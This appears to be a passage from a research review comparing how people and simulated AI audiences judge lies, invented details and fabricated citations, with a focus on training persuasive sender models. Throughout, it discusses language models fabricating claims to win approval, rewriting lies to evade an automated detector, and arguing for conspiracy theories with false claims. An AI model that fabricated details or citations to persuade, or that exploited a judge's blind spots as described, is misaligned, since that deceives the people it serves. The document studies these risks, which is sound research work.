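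Other results show the opposite. For *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play characters such as an FBI agent and an undergraduate, and judge whether real people in recordings were lying. In 12 studies with more than 19,000 simulated participants, Gemini's bias depended on the setting. It called 71.7% of statements true when people described their feelings about friends, but called more than three-quarters of people liars when they denied cheating in a game. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that in one study it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

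This suspicion lowered Gemini's accuracy when most of the interviewees were honest. People judge one set of interviews correctly more than 70% of the time, but Gemini's accuracy on it fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. Changing the persona made no meaningful difference to Gemini's accuracy or bias, so a designer cannot count on a suspicious persona to produce realistic suspicion.

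Telling models how lying works had a much larger effect than giving them a persona. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models the main principles of one of seven theories of deception and had them judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. In half of the 39,200 judgments, the models also received passages from research on the theory. They were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of statements true, which is very close to the human average.

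The theories changed how suspicious the models were, but barely improved their ability to tell lies from truths. The share of statements the models called true ranged from 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give details that others could check, to 88.1% with truth-default theory. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. The passages from research made no significant difference to accuracy and lowered the share of statements judged true by less than three percentage points. Under the verifiability approach, a sender could try to look honest by inventing details that sound easy to check.

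Models can help senders too. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewriting lies to look truthful to an automated lie detector, while people were better at making truths look deceptive.

### Suspicion and the incentive to lie

A suspicious audience discourages lying only under certain conditions, because it may suspect honest senders as well. The break-even rule ignored this possibility by giving the honest message a value of zero. Let *f* be the probability that a receiver wrongly suspects an honest message, and suppose that suspicion costs the sender *c* whether or not it is justified. The honest message is then worth −*fc*, and the advantage of lying is

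(1 − *q*)*g* − (*q* − *f*)*c*.

As before, *q* is the probability that the receiver detects a lie, and *g* is the gain from an undetected lie. The first part of the formula is the gain from the lie when the receiver believes it. The second is the extra suspicion the lie attracts compared with an honest message. If *f* is zero, the formula is the same as the earlier one.

The table applies it to some of the results above, using the earlier illustrative values of 6 points for *g* and 30 for *c*. For the four models, *q* and *f* are calculated from their accuracy and truth bias, assuming half the statements were true. The last row shows a hypothetical audience that never suspects anyone.

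| Receiver | Lies it suspects (*q*) | Truths it suspects (*f*) | Advantage of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Bond and DePaulo's analysis | 47% | 39% | +0.8 |
| Four models with theories of deception | 46% | 37% | +0.5 |
| Gemini judging denials of cheating | 86% | 81% | −0.7 |
| An audience that suspects nobody | 0% | 0% | +6.0 |

Neither people nor models can tell lies from truths well enough to penalise liars much more than truth-tellers. The rows differ most in how often the receiver believes a lie. An audience as trusting as the most truth-biased models that Markowitz and Hancock tested would be close to the last row, and would reward lying far more than real people do.

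Lying is unprofitable here mainly because Gemini treats hardly anyone as truthful. Using Gemini as the audience in training would therefore punish most honest pitches too. General suspicion may have even less effect when the audience has to choose one of two pitches, as El and Zou's shoppers did.

The rates in the table come from people and models that had been told to look for lies. Without that instruction, both would probably label fewer statements as lies. The experiments also used other people's stories and opinions, so the rates may differ for advertisements.

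### How well the hypothesis holds up

The idea that simulated people are too sceptical of familiar falsehoods has some support. Aher and colleagues' simulated participants were too accurate about quantities, and in Proma and colleagues' experiment the reasoning models' first ratings of mostly false statements were lower than people's. But knowing a quantity is different from rejecting a myth, and Proma and colleagues' averages mixed true statements with false ones. Choi and colleagues' surveys were a better test, but the reported results give only the size of the models' errors, not their direction. Their results on individual traits also suggest that the answer varies with the persona, whereas the simple formula pulls every persona towards the same view.

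The evidence that simulated people are too trusting of unfamiliar lies was strong in 2024 and is now more mixed. The models Markowitz and Hancock tested were clearly more trusting than people, and the reasoning models tested in 2025 were still more trusting, but by less. The four models tested in 2026 were about as trusting as people on average, but this may be a coincidence, because every prompt in that study described a theory of deception and other theories would have changed the average.

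Gemini's judgments of people who denied cheating contradict the hypothesis more directly. It disbelieved most of these people, even though it could not tell who had cheated. It may have treated the accusation as a sign of guilt, since it was trusting when people talked about their friends. A model might therefore trust a seller in an ordinary online store but distrust a defendant who made the same claim in court. However, Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror, which had been told to treat all the evidence as true, shows that instructions can override such a tendency.

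None of these experiments showed both familiar myths and unfamiliar lies to the same people and to their simulated counterparts, so the full hypothesis remains untested. The 2026 study's results do suggest that developers could mislead themselves by rewriting the prompt for an overly trusting simulated audience until it is as suspicious as real people. That audience may still be no better at telling which of two pitches is false.

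## How do people and simulated judges react to invented details, figures and citations?

Invented details, figures and citations can make a text more convincing to people. These inventions also sway models, though not always in the same direction. Only one of the recent studies below compared people and models on the same faulty texts, and it used LLMs as judges, not as personas.

### Why a concrete detail persuades

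Someone writing a pitch for a laptop sleeve can call it "well padded" or say it has 6 mm of padding. The figure is more informative, and it suggests that the writer measured the sleeve or read its specifications. If the rival pitch doesn't mention thickness, the figure also gives the shopper a reason to choose between them. An invented figure has the same effects until somebody checks it.

In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the appeal of precision using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that speakers say what they believe to be true and give as much detail as is useful, but no more. If a friend reports a marathon winner's time to a fraction of a second, the fraction presumably matters. In a pilot study of 45 people, 82% thought such a report was more likely than a rounded one to convey that the race was close.

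In the main experiment, 112 people estimated what a retailer had paid for a DVD drive. Their guesses averaged $8.20 below the selling price when the retailer gave that price as $30, but only $4.70 below it when the retailer gave the more precise price of $29.75.

Precision also affects whom people trust. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a study by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer in which 163 people played a price-guessing game. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who gave more precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans can exploit this preference with false precision.

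Trusting precise people is normally sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates and found that more precise estimates tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. A language model can break the link between precision and accuracy because it can write "6 mm" as easily as "well padded", whether or not it has information about the sleeve.

Figures can have a large effect on belief. In an experiment on climate change, *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* found that people who read a numerical statement about scientists' agreement gave estimates about 13 percentage points higher than people who read one without a number, and were about 20 points more confident. The statements concerned a real consensus, and some participants may simply have repeated the number they had read. But a reader who can't tell that a figure is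 false could repeat it just as confidently.

### When precision stops helping

Zhang and Schwarz found that precision had no effect when it didn't seem to be a person's choice. When participants believed that a computer program had calculated the DVD drive's average price from several shops, they guessed a cost $7.60 below a round price and $8.10 below a precise one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Precision also made no clear difference when it was irrelevant to the question. Hearing that the fifth-ranked basketball player made 50.2% of his shots, instead of 50%, raised estimates for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3%, but not for the 108th-ranked player.

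Their earlier research found that precision also loses its influence when the speaker seems untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent, so real shoppers may trust an advertisement's figures less than a friend's. None of these experiments tested whether simulated shoppers make the same distinction.

More precise figures can be less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, gave 3,422 Americans an invented lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Some saw 2%, while others saw figures such as 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. The whole number was the most believable, and 7% to 10% more participants called it highly believable than any version with decimals. The overall effect was small, and when participants compared two of the figures directly, large majorities found them equally believable.

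*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* connects such results with psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten's principle that an estimate should be only as precise as the subject allows. Giving a single figure for something nobody can calculate makes a speaker less credible. The paper also cites research in which confidence backfired once people could see how accurate the speaker had been. A human reader might therefore accept an invented claim that a sleeve has 6 mm of padding but doubt one that it prevents 93.7% of damage. A sender trained on real readers could learn to prefer the first kind of claim.

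### Citations that people rarely check

Citations similarly suggest that evidence exists, even if nobody reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it revealed a web address. Some participants saw random addresses, taken from the citations for other people's questions.

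Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that random ones raised it by 0.268 points less, a gain of only 0.126. They conclude in their abstract that even random citations increased trust, but both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

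The apparent penalty for random citations is doubtful too. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%), and until they did, random citations looked the same as valid ones. To produce an average penalty of 0.268, each check would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points. Yet the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the penalty probably came from other differences between the two groups of participants.

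People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious. Discovering a random address did not noticeably reduce their trust in later answers. The researchers recorded only hovering, so their results don't show how people react when they open a source and find that it doesn't support the answer.

A larger study found that citations can help an answer even when they are irrelevant. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and picked the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They then estimated how the citations affected the odds that answer A would beat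 answer B:

log(odds that A wins) = 0.29*S* + 0.27*I* + other terms.

*S* is how many more supporting citations A has than B, and *I* is how many more irrelevant ones it has, both on a normalised scale. One extra unit of supporting citations multiplies A's odds by about 1.34, and one extra unit of irrelevant citations by about 1.31. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

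This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other strengths. "Irrelevant" also covers faults ranging from an invented connection to a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. Still, these users were evaluating answers to their own questions and could open the sources, yet they showed little sign of preferring citations that supported the text.

Researchers were more demanding. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers, and a smaller set of 169 comparisons judged by people with PhD-level training. Both groups preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but contained fewer citations overall. The judges in the smaller set also penalised mismatches, such as a citation in the text with no entry in the reference list. An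 increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. A simulated audience that ignores faulty citations might therefore represent the public fairly well but researchers poorly.

### How model judges treat false references

Early tests gave mixed evidence on whether model judges defer to authority. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) added book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to answers, following a method from Chen and colleagues' study of human and model judges, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models pairs of real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which side the models took.

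Wan and colleagues then had a language model rewrite pages to include scientific references. The rewritten pages did no better, and sometimes worse, than pages with only "Thanks for reading!" added at the end. Adding a statement at the top that the page was about the question helped much more. Wan and colleagues contrasted these results with earlier research on what people find credible, but did not show the pages to people. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also now old.

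Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested newer models on true and false claims about science, law, medicine and general knowledge. Each claim appeared with a real citation, an invented one or none, and another model checked the answers against the truth. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, invented citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
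|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as denials of correct facts. If so, an invented citation made GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku more sceptical of true and false claims alike, and they rejected more of both. Theories of deception produced a similar general suspicion in the lie-detection experiments. Gemma, by contrast, became less accurate. A sender trained with an audience of Gemma models might learn that invented citations help its false claims, while one trained with GPT models might learn to leave them out.

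Real citations also led six of the seven models to make more errors on true claims, so the models were not reacting only to the fabrication. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, such as a law journal cited for a medical fact, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference, and an invented article in an obscure journal had about as much influence as one in *Nature*.

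Hou and colleagues provide the closest comparison between models and people. They gave four LLM judges the same pairs of answers that human researchers had compared. Unlike the researchers, the judges did not clearly penalise mismatched citations. The judges could not open the sources, but a missing entry is visible in the answer itself. The researchers may have been reacting partly to other faults they found in the sources. With only 169 comparisons, the analysis could also have missed a modest penalty from the judges.

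The same judges did react when Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. Nobody showed the damaged lists to people, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed more.

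These drops also don't prove that the judges recognised false information. Incorrect past years caused larger drops than future years, although a future publication date is obviously wrong. The judges may have disliked old references more than impossible ones. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) supports this explanation, since judges favoured answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950 when only the label changed. However, Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for newer citations in their larger dataset, and a preference for recent work would not explain why future years also caused drops.

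In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the judges also preferred answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown author's, in that order. They hardly ever mentioned the labels when explaining their choices, and on one of the two datasets, four of the six judges never mentioned the date. So a developer who reads simulated shoppers' written thoughts can't rule out that an invented credential influenced them. The size of the labels' effect varied between models. In an earlier version of the test, *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the dates on pieces of creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%.

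Hou and colleagues also report a result that may matter more for sales pitches than any finding about citations. In their larger dataset, both people and models preferred answers with content that the competing answer lacked, and all four models had a much stronger preference than people did. An invented detail adds this kind of content. If simulated shoppers share the preference, they would give a pitch more credit than people do for naming a material that its rival leaves out. However, the extra content in these answers was not necessarily false, and in the smaller dataset only one of the four models showed the preference.

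### The reactions side by side

The table brings these results together. A dash means that the studies above did not test the combination.

| Type of detail | Effect on people | Effect on models | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise price instead of a round one | Estimates stayed closer to the price (Zhang and Schwarz) | – | – |
| Needless decimals in a health risk | Slightly less believable (Witteman and colleagues) | – | – |
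| Random citations | Little or no gain in trust over no citations (Ding and colleagues) | – | – |
| Irrelevant citations | Preferred almost as much as supporting ones (Miroyan and colleagues) | – | – |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | 10.1 points less likely to win (Hou and colleagues) | No clear penalty from four judges (Hou and colleagues) | Yes |
| Wrong years or scrambled titles in references | – | Preference fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points (Hou and colleagues) | – |
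| Invented citation for a true claim | – | Errors rose by 3 to 22 points (Khurana and colleagues) | – |
| Invented citation for a false claim | – | Errors fell in three models and rose in three (Khurana and colleagues) | – |
| Invented product material, with personas as shoppers | – | – | – |

In the one row with results for both people and models, models seem more lenient, but that row concerns a formal fault in scientific answers. Only the last row would show whether El and Zou's simulated shoppers reward invented details, such as the silicone watch case, that real shoppers would not.

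### One pitch, three readers

Readers with different information could reach different verdicts on the same pitch. Suppose a product sheet says only that a laptop sleeve fits 14-inch laptops, is grey, and has a padded interior and a zip. The honest pitch reads: "Protect your 14-inch laptop with this slim grey sleeve, with a padded interior and a secure zip." The other is identical except that it says "a padded neoprene interior". Neoprene is a synthetic rubber that manufacturers often use for such sleeves.

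| Fact | Real shopper | Persona without the sheet | Judge with the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoprene is a plausible material | Perhaps knows | Probably knows | Probably knows |
| The sheet doesn't mention neoprene | Knows only if the shop displays the sheet | Cannot know | Knows |
| Whether the sleeve is really neoprene | May find out from reviews or after delivery | Cannot know | Cannot know |

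Only one of the two pitches shown to the persona names a material, but the honest writer might have left the material out. The judge can detect that the claim is unsupported but not that it is false, because the writer may have guessed correctly.

A little probability shows how much belief the invented word can earn. Let *p* be the probability that a sleeve like this is neoprene before anyone reads the pitch. Suppose that a share *h* of writers know the material and mention neoprene whenever it is true and never when it is false, while the rest always mention it. A reader who sees the word should then believe it with probability

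*p* / (*p* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 40%, the word raises belief to 87% when nine in ten writers are honest and to 57% when only half are. When none are, the word carries no information and belief stays at 40%. The judge should also stay at 40% if it knows the writer had only the sheet to work from. The persona and the judge can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree by 47 points.

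The weak point is the persona's estimate of *h*, which presumably reflects ordinary sellers, who often know what their products are made of. As training teaches a sender to invent materials, the true value of *h* falls, but each new simulated shopper starts with the same trust as the last. Real shoppers who keep receiving the wrong material could become more suspicious.

A simulated receiver can also become more suspicious if it has a record of earlier exchanges. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model carried out 14 linked business consulting tasks while another supervised it. The supervisor kept project documents and summaries of earlier exchanges, and updated a trust score after every attempt. Across 11 models, more deception was associated with lower trust, even when the work looked good. The researchers had explicitly instructed the supervisor to track trust, whereas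 El and Zou's shoppers judged each pair of pitches without knowing whether the sender's earlier claims had been true.

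## Do real people check claims and punish those that prove false?

Real people do punish liars, but rarely when they are choosing. They seldom check a claim before acting on it, and when they do, the search can make a false claim look true. The heavier penalties tend to come later, from disappointed customers, regulators and courts. El and Zou suggest that real users would penalise fabrication. They may therefore be right about a company that sells to the same public for years, but wrong about a person who chooses once between two pitches.

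### Looking a claim up

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which most internet users said they checked facts online at least once a day. But Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over the citations in only about a tenth of the answers that had them.

Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching online helps people tell true news from false. In five experiments, Americans read popular news articles, usually within three days of publication, and judged whether each was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct. In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers asked one group to search online before judging and did not ask the other group to. In the other three, each person judged an article, searched,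 and judged it again. The table shows how searching changed the share of people who called an article true, in percentage points. The last column subtracts the change for false articles from the change for true ones, so a positive number means people became better at telling them apart.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
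| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Same people, articles several months old | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Same people, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. It also tended to increase belief in true articles, although the increases in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance, so it seems to have made people more trusting in general. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their verdict to false.

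The likely reason is that search engines often have little reliable material on a false story, a gap researchers call a data void. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed into Google and which results they saw. When people searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. Belief rose only among people whose results included poorer sources. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the people who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

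In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 searches from the fifth experiment and argue that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who ended up rejecting a false article had made 1.8 searches on average, compared with 1.5 for those who believed it. Their search terms also shared fewer words with the headline, and their results came from somewhat better sources. But people who were suspicious from the start may have searched longer and more carefully, so better searching may be a result of doubt as well as a cause of it.

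Searching has helped in other settings. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that the average credibility rating 104 viewers gave to misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after an internet search. These viewers already doubted the videos before searching, whereas about 30% of the people in Aslett and colleagues' first experiment believed a false article without searching.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 people language models' answers to general questions. Some answers were correct, and others contained a minor or major fabrication. People who saw search results alongside the answers, or ran a search themselves, rated both kinds of fabrication as less accurate than the control group did. They also gave the model a lower overall rating, a small reputational penalty. But the researchers supplied either the results or a ready-made search query,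 so participants did not have to come up with good search terms, which is where many of Aslett and colleagues' participants seem to have gone wrong.

A search can similarly mislead a shopper who doubts that a watch case is silicone. If the only pages about the case repeat the seller's description, searching for its name and "silicone" will appear to confirm the claim. Internet access therefore does not guarantee that real people detect more invented details than simulated shoppers do.

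### Does the falsehood do the persuading?

Three sets of experiments with AI persuaders suggest that people who don't check claims find false arguments only slightly less convincing than true ones, if at all. The experiments differ on whether falsehoods make the AI more persuasive or merely accompany its persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. In its experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part, and 19 language models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers compared opinions after these conversations with those of a control group, and used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

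The most effective prompt was an instruction to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

Selecting replies by their likely effect on people also reduced accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change, then used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. For two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In these experiments, real people did not penalise falsehood enough to prevent this loss of accuracy.

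Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the falsehoods were a by-product of making more factual claims. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but they also got more of them wrong. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no positive link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion. When they told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, while its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a drop that chance could explain.

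That last test was weak. Even if the model made 25 claims in each conversation, an increase of 2.5 percentage points would add less than one false claim, too few to have much effect either way. The results are better evidence that people give a false claim about as much credit as a true one. If so, a sender gains little by lying when it has enough true material, but has a reason to make up claims when it runs out.

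*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where true material is scarce. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale and how many of the model's checkable claims were clearly false.

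| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguments for the theory | False claims | Change after arguments against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

On average, the first two versions promoted a conspiracy theory about as effectively as they debunked one. The instruction to be accurate cut the promotion effect by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the debunking effect.

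Part of that drop occurred because the model did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. This suggests that falsehoods supplied about a third of the persuasive force, although the instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious. Much of the rest probably came from paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which a check for false claims alone would miss.

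In the fourth experiment, which used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence, more lying did not mean more persuasion. When Claude Opus 4.6 promoted a theory, 41% of its claims were false and belief rose by 23.2 points. For Grok 4, the figures were 82% and 20.9 points, and for Gemini 3 Pro, 89% and 16.1 points. This suggests that the number of lies is a poor guide to their effect, but it does not show that lying backfires, because the models differ in many other ways. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points.

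People did not punish the models that misled them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the model followed its instructions, ratings slightly favoured the models that argued against the theories. But this advantage did not depend on how many false claims the model made, so people do not seem to have marked it down for inaccuracy.

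Participants did revise their beliefs once they were told that the model had misled them. This happened in a second conversation after the first experiment, which also rebutted the model's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Few people receive such a quick and complete correction in ordinary life, and researchers disagree about how well corrections work. Chan and Albarracin (2025), for example, published a reply to critics who maintain that corrections of scientific misinformation are effective.

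### Paying for a wrong answer

The participants in these experiments lost nothing if they believed a falsehood. By contrast, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A persuader, who was a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders also earned money for success. The rules banned web searches, so quiz takers had to rely on what they knew.

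Without a persuader, people answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a person did. In a second study, DeepSeek-V3 lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. A financial stake therefore did not protect people from deception, although most still rejected the wrong answer.

This experiment cannot show whether false arguments persuade better than true ones, because it varied whether the persuader's conclusion was false, not how the persuader argued for it. Claude's advantage over human persuaders seems to have come partly from its confident style, which included words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". However, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies, including an earlier version of this one, and found no overall difference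 in persuasiveness between models and people.

Quiz takers dealt with Claude repeatedly, and they became less likely to follow its wrong advice as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Their use of its correct advice did not clearly decline. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which suggests that they had seen through it. Afterwards, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This loss is part of *c* in the break-even rule, but the sender incurs it on later questions, which a one-off choice leaves out.

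After quiz takers caught a human persuader misleading them, however, they followed that person's advice almost as often as before (59.1% compared with 60.0%). People may therefore be harsher on a machine they catch misleading them than on another person.

People may also penalise AI-generated content that has not misled them. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 people chose between advertisements made by a model and by human professionals. They preferred the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time, but correctly recognising that a model had made one reduced its appeal by 21.2 percentage points. That penalty was for the advertisement's origin, not for a false claim, so a survey in which people turn against AI-written pitches is not evidence that they detect or punish lies.

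People can also turn down a suspicious request without identifying a lie. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot ask some people to donate to a charity and others to hand over money for no particular cause. The odds of success were about 85% lower for the second request. A short tutorial on how language models work reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% across these requests and a hotel recommendation. The tutorial may therefore have made people generally more guarded.

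### What happens in markets

Buyers who spend their own money can fall for false claims too. For *Price, Quality, and Reputation* (2006), Jin and Kato bought baseball cards on eBay and had professionals grade them. Some buyers paid more for cards that sellers said were in excellent condition, but the cards they received were no better, and sellers defrauded them more often. The claims raised prices because buyers could not inspect the cards first.

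Buyers can learn from reviews that a seller has disappointed earlier customers. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that an eBay seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative feedback. Buyers also complain about slow delivery and damaged goods, so sellers are penalized for disappointing customers in general, not only for deceiving them. The penalty still gives honest sellers an advantage that does not show up in a single choice between two descriptions.

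But dishonest sellers can manipulate reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed Amazon products whose sellers had paid for favourable reviews. Average ratings rose for a short time, and the manipulation increased sales. After the sellers stopped paying, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, so the punishment came from people who had already bought the product.

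Health products are often credence goods, so buyers may never discover that a claim about them is false. *Demand for "Healthy" Products* (Rao and Wang, 2017) examined sales of four products whose makers had to drop false claims after action by the US Federal Trade Commission. Monthly revenue fell by 12% to 67%. The decline suggests that the claims had been attracting buyers, and that shoppers had not punished them enough to make them unprofitable before the regulator stepped in. Some of the decline could also have come from buyers punishing the lie after bad publicity about the case, not just from the loss of the claims' appeal.

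This fits the results of Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets for credence goods, where requiring sellers to provide adequate quality disciplined them much better than reputation did. Reviews should work better for a watch case, because a buyer who expects silicone and receives hard plastic will notice.

### What happens in politics

Voters can learn that a politician's claim is false and support the politician anyway. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) tested corrections of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not measurably change how favourably people viewed him. These voters detected the falsehood but did not punish it, so *c* was close to zero.

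Politicians may lose little support over one exposed falsehood, but repeated falsehoods can lose them more. In *Does truth matter to voters?*, Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) showed Australians fact-checks of statements by politicians from both main parties. Support barely changed when the fact-checks confirmed as many statements as they refuted, but it fell when refutations clearly outnumbered confirmations. El and Zou's simulated voters saw only one statement from each candidate, so they could not respond to a record of falsehoods.

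People also have reputations to protect, which makes it harder for a sender to get them to spread its message. In the fourth of Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with a model, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against the theories, the share of people willing to post in favour of them fell by 23.9 percentage points. It rose by only 8.8 points after Claude argued for the theories and 8.5 points after Grok did, and chance could explain both increases. Yet arguments for and against the theories changed private beliefs by similar amounts.

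Simulated respondents could easily fail to show this reluctance, because in Choi and colleagues' surveys their willingness to share followed their belief too closely. But the posts in Costello and colleagues' experiment were hypothetical, and people may behave differently on a real platform.

### Punishment that arrives later

Some of the most severe penalties come from institutions with the power or the professional duty to check. Nahar and colleagues mention lawyers in New York and Texas who faced serious consequences after citing court cases that a language model had invented, and Air Canada, which was liable after its chatbot gave passengers inaccurate information. A court can look up a citation, demand documents and order compensation, none of which a passenger can do while reading a chatbot's answer.

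The table compares who can discover a falsehood in each setting and when the sender pays for it.

| Setting | Who can discover the falsehood | When the sender pays |
|---|---|---|
| One choice by a simulated audience | The model, from the text and its training | At once, by losing the choice |
| One choice in a survey of people | Participants, mostly from what they already know | At once, by losing the choice |
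| Repeated dealings with one customer | The customer, after using the product | At the next purchase |
| A marketplace with refunds and reviews | Earlier buyers | Days or weeks later |
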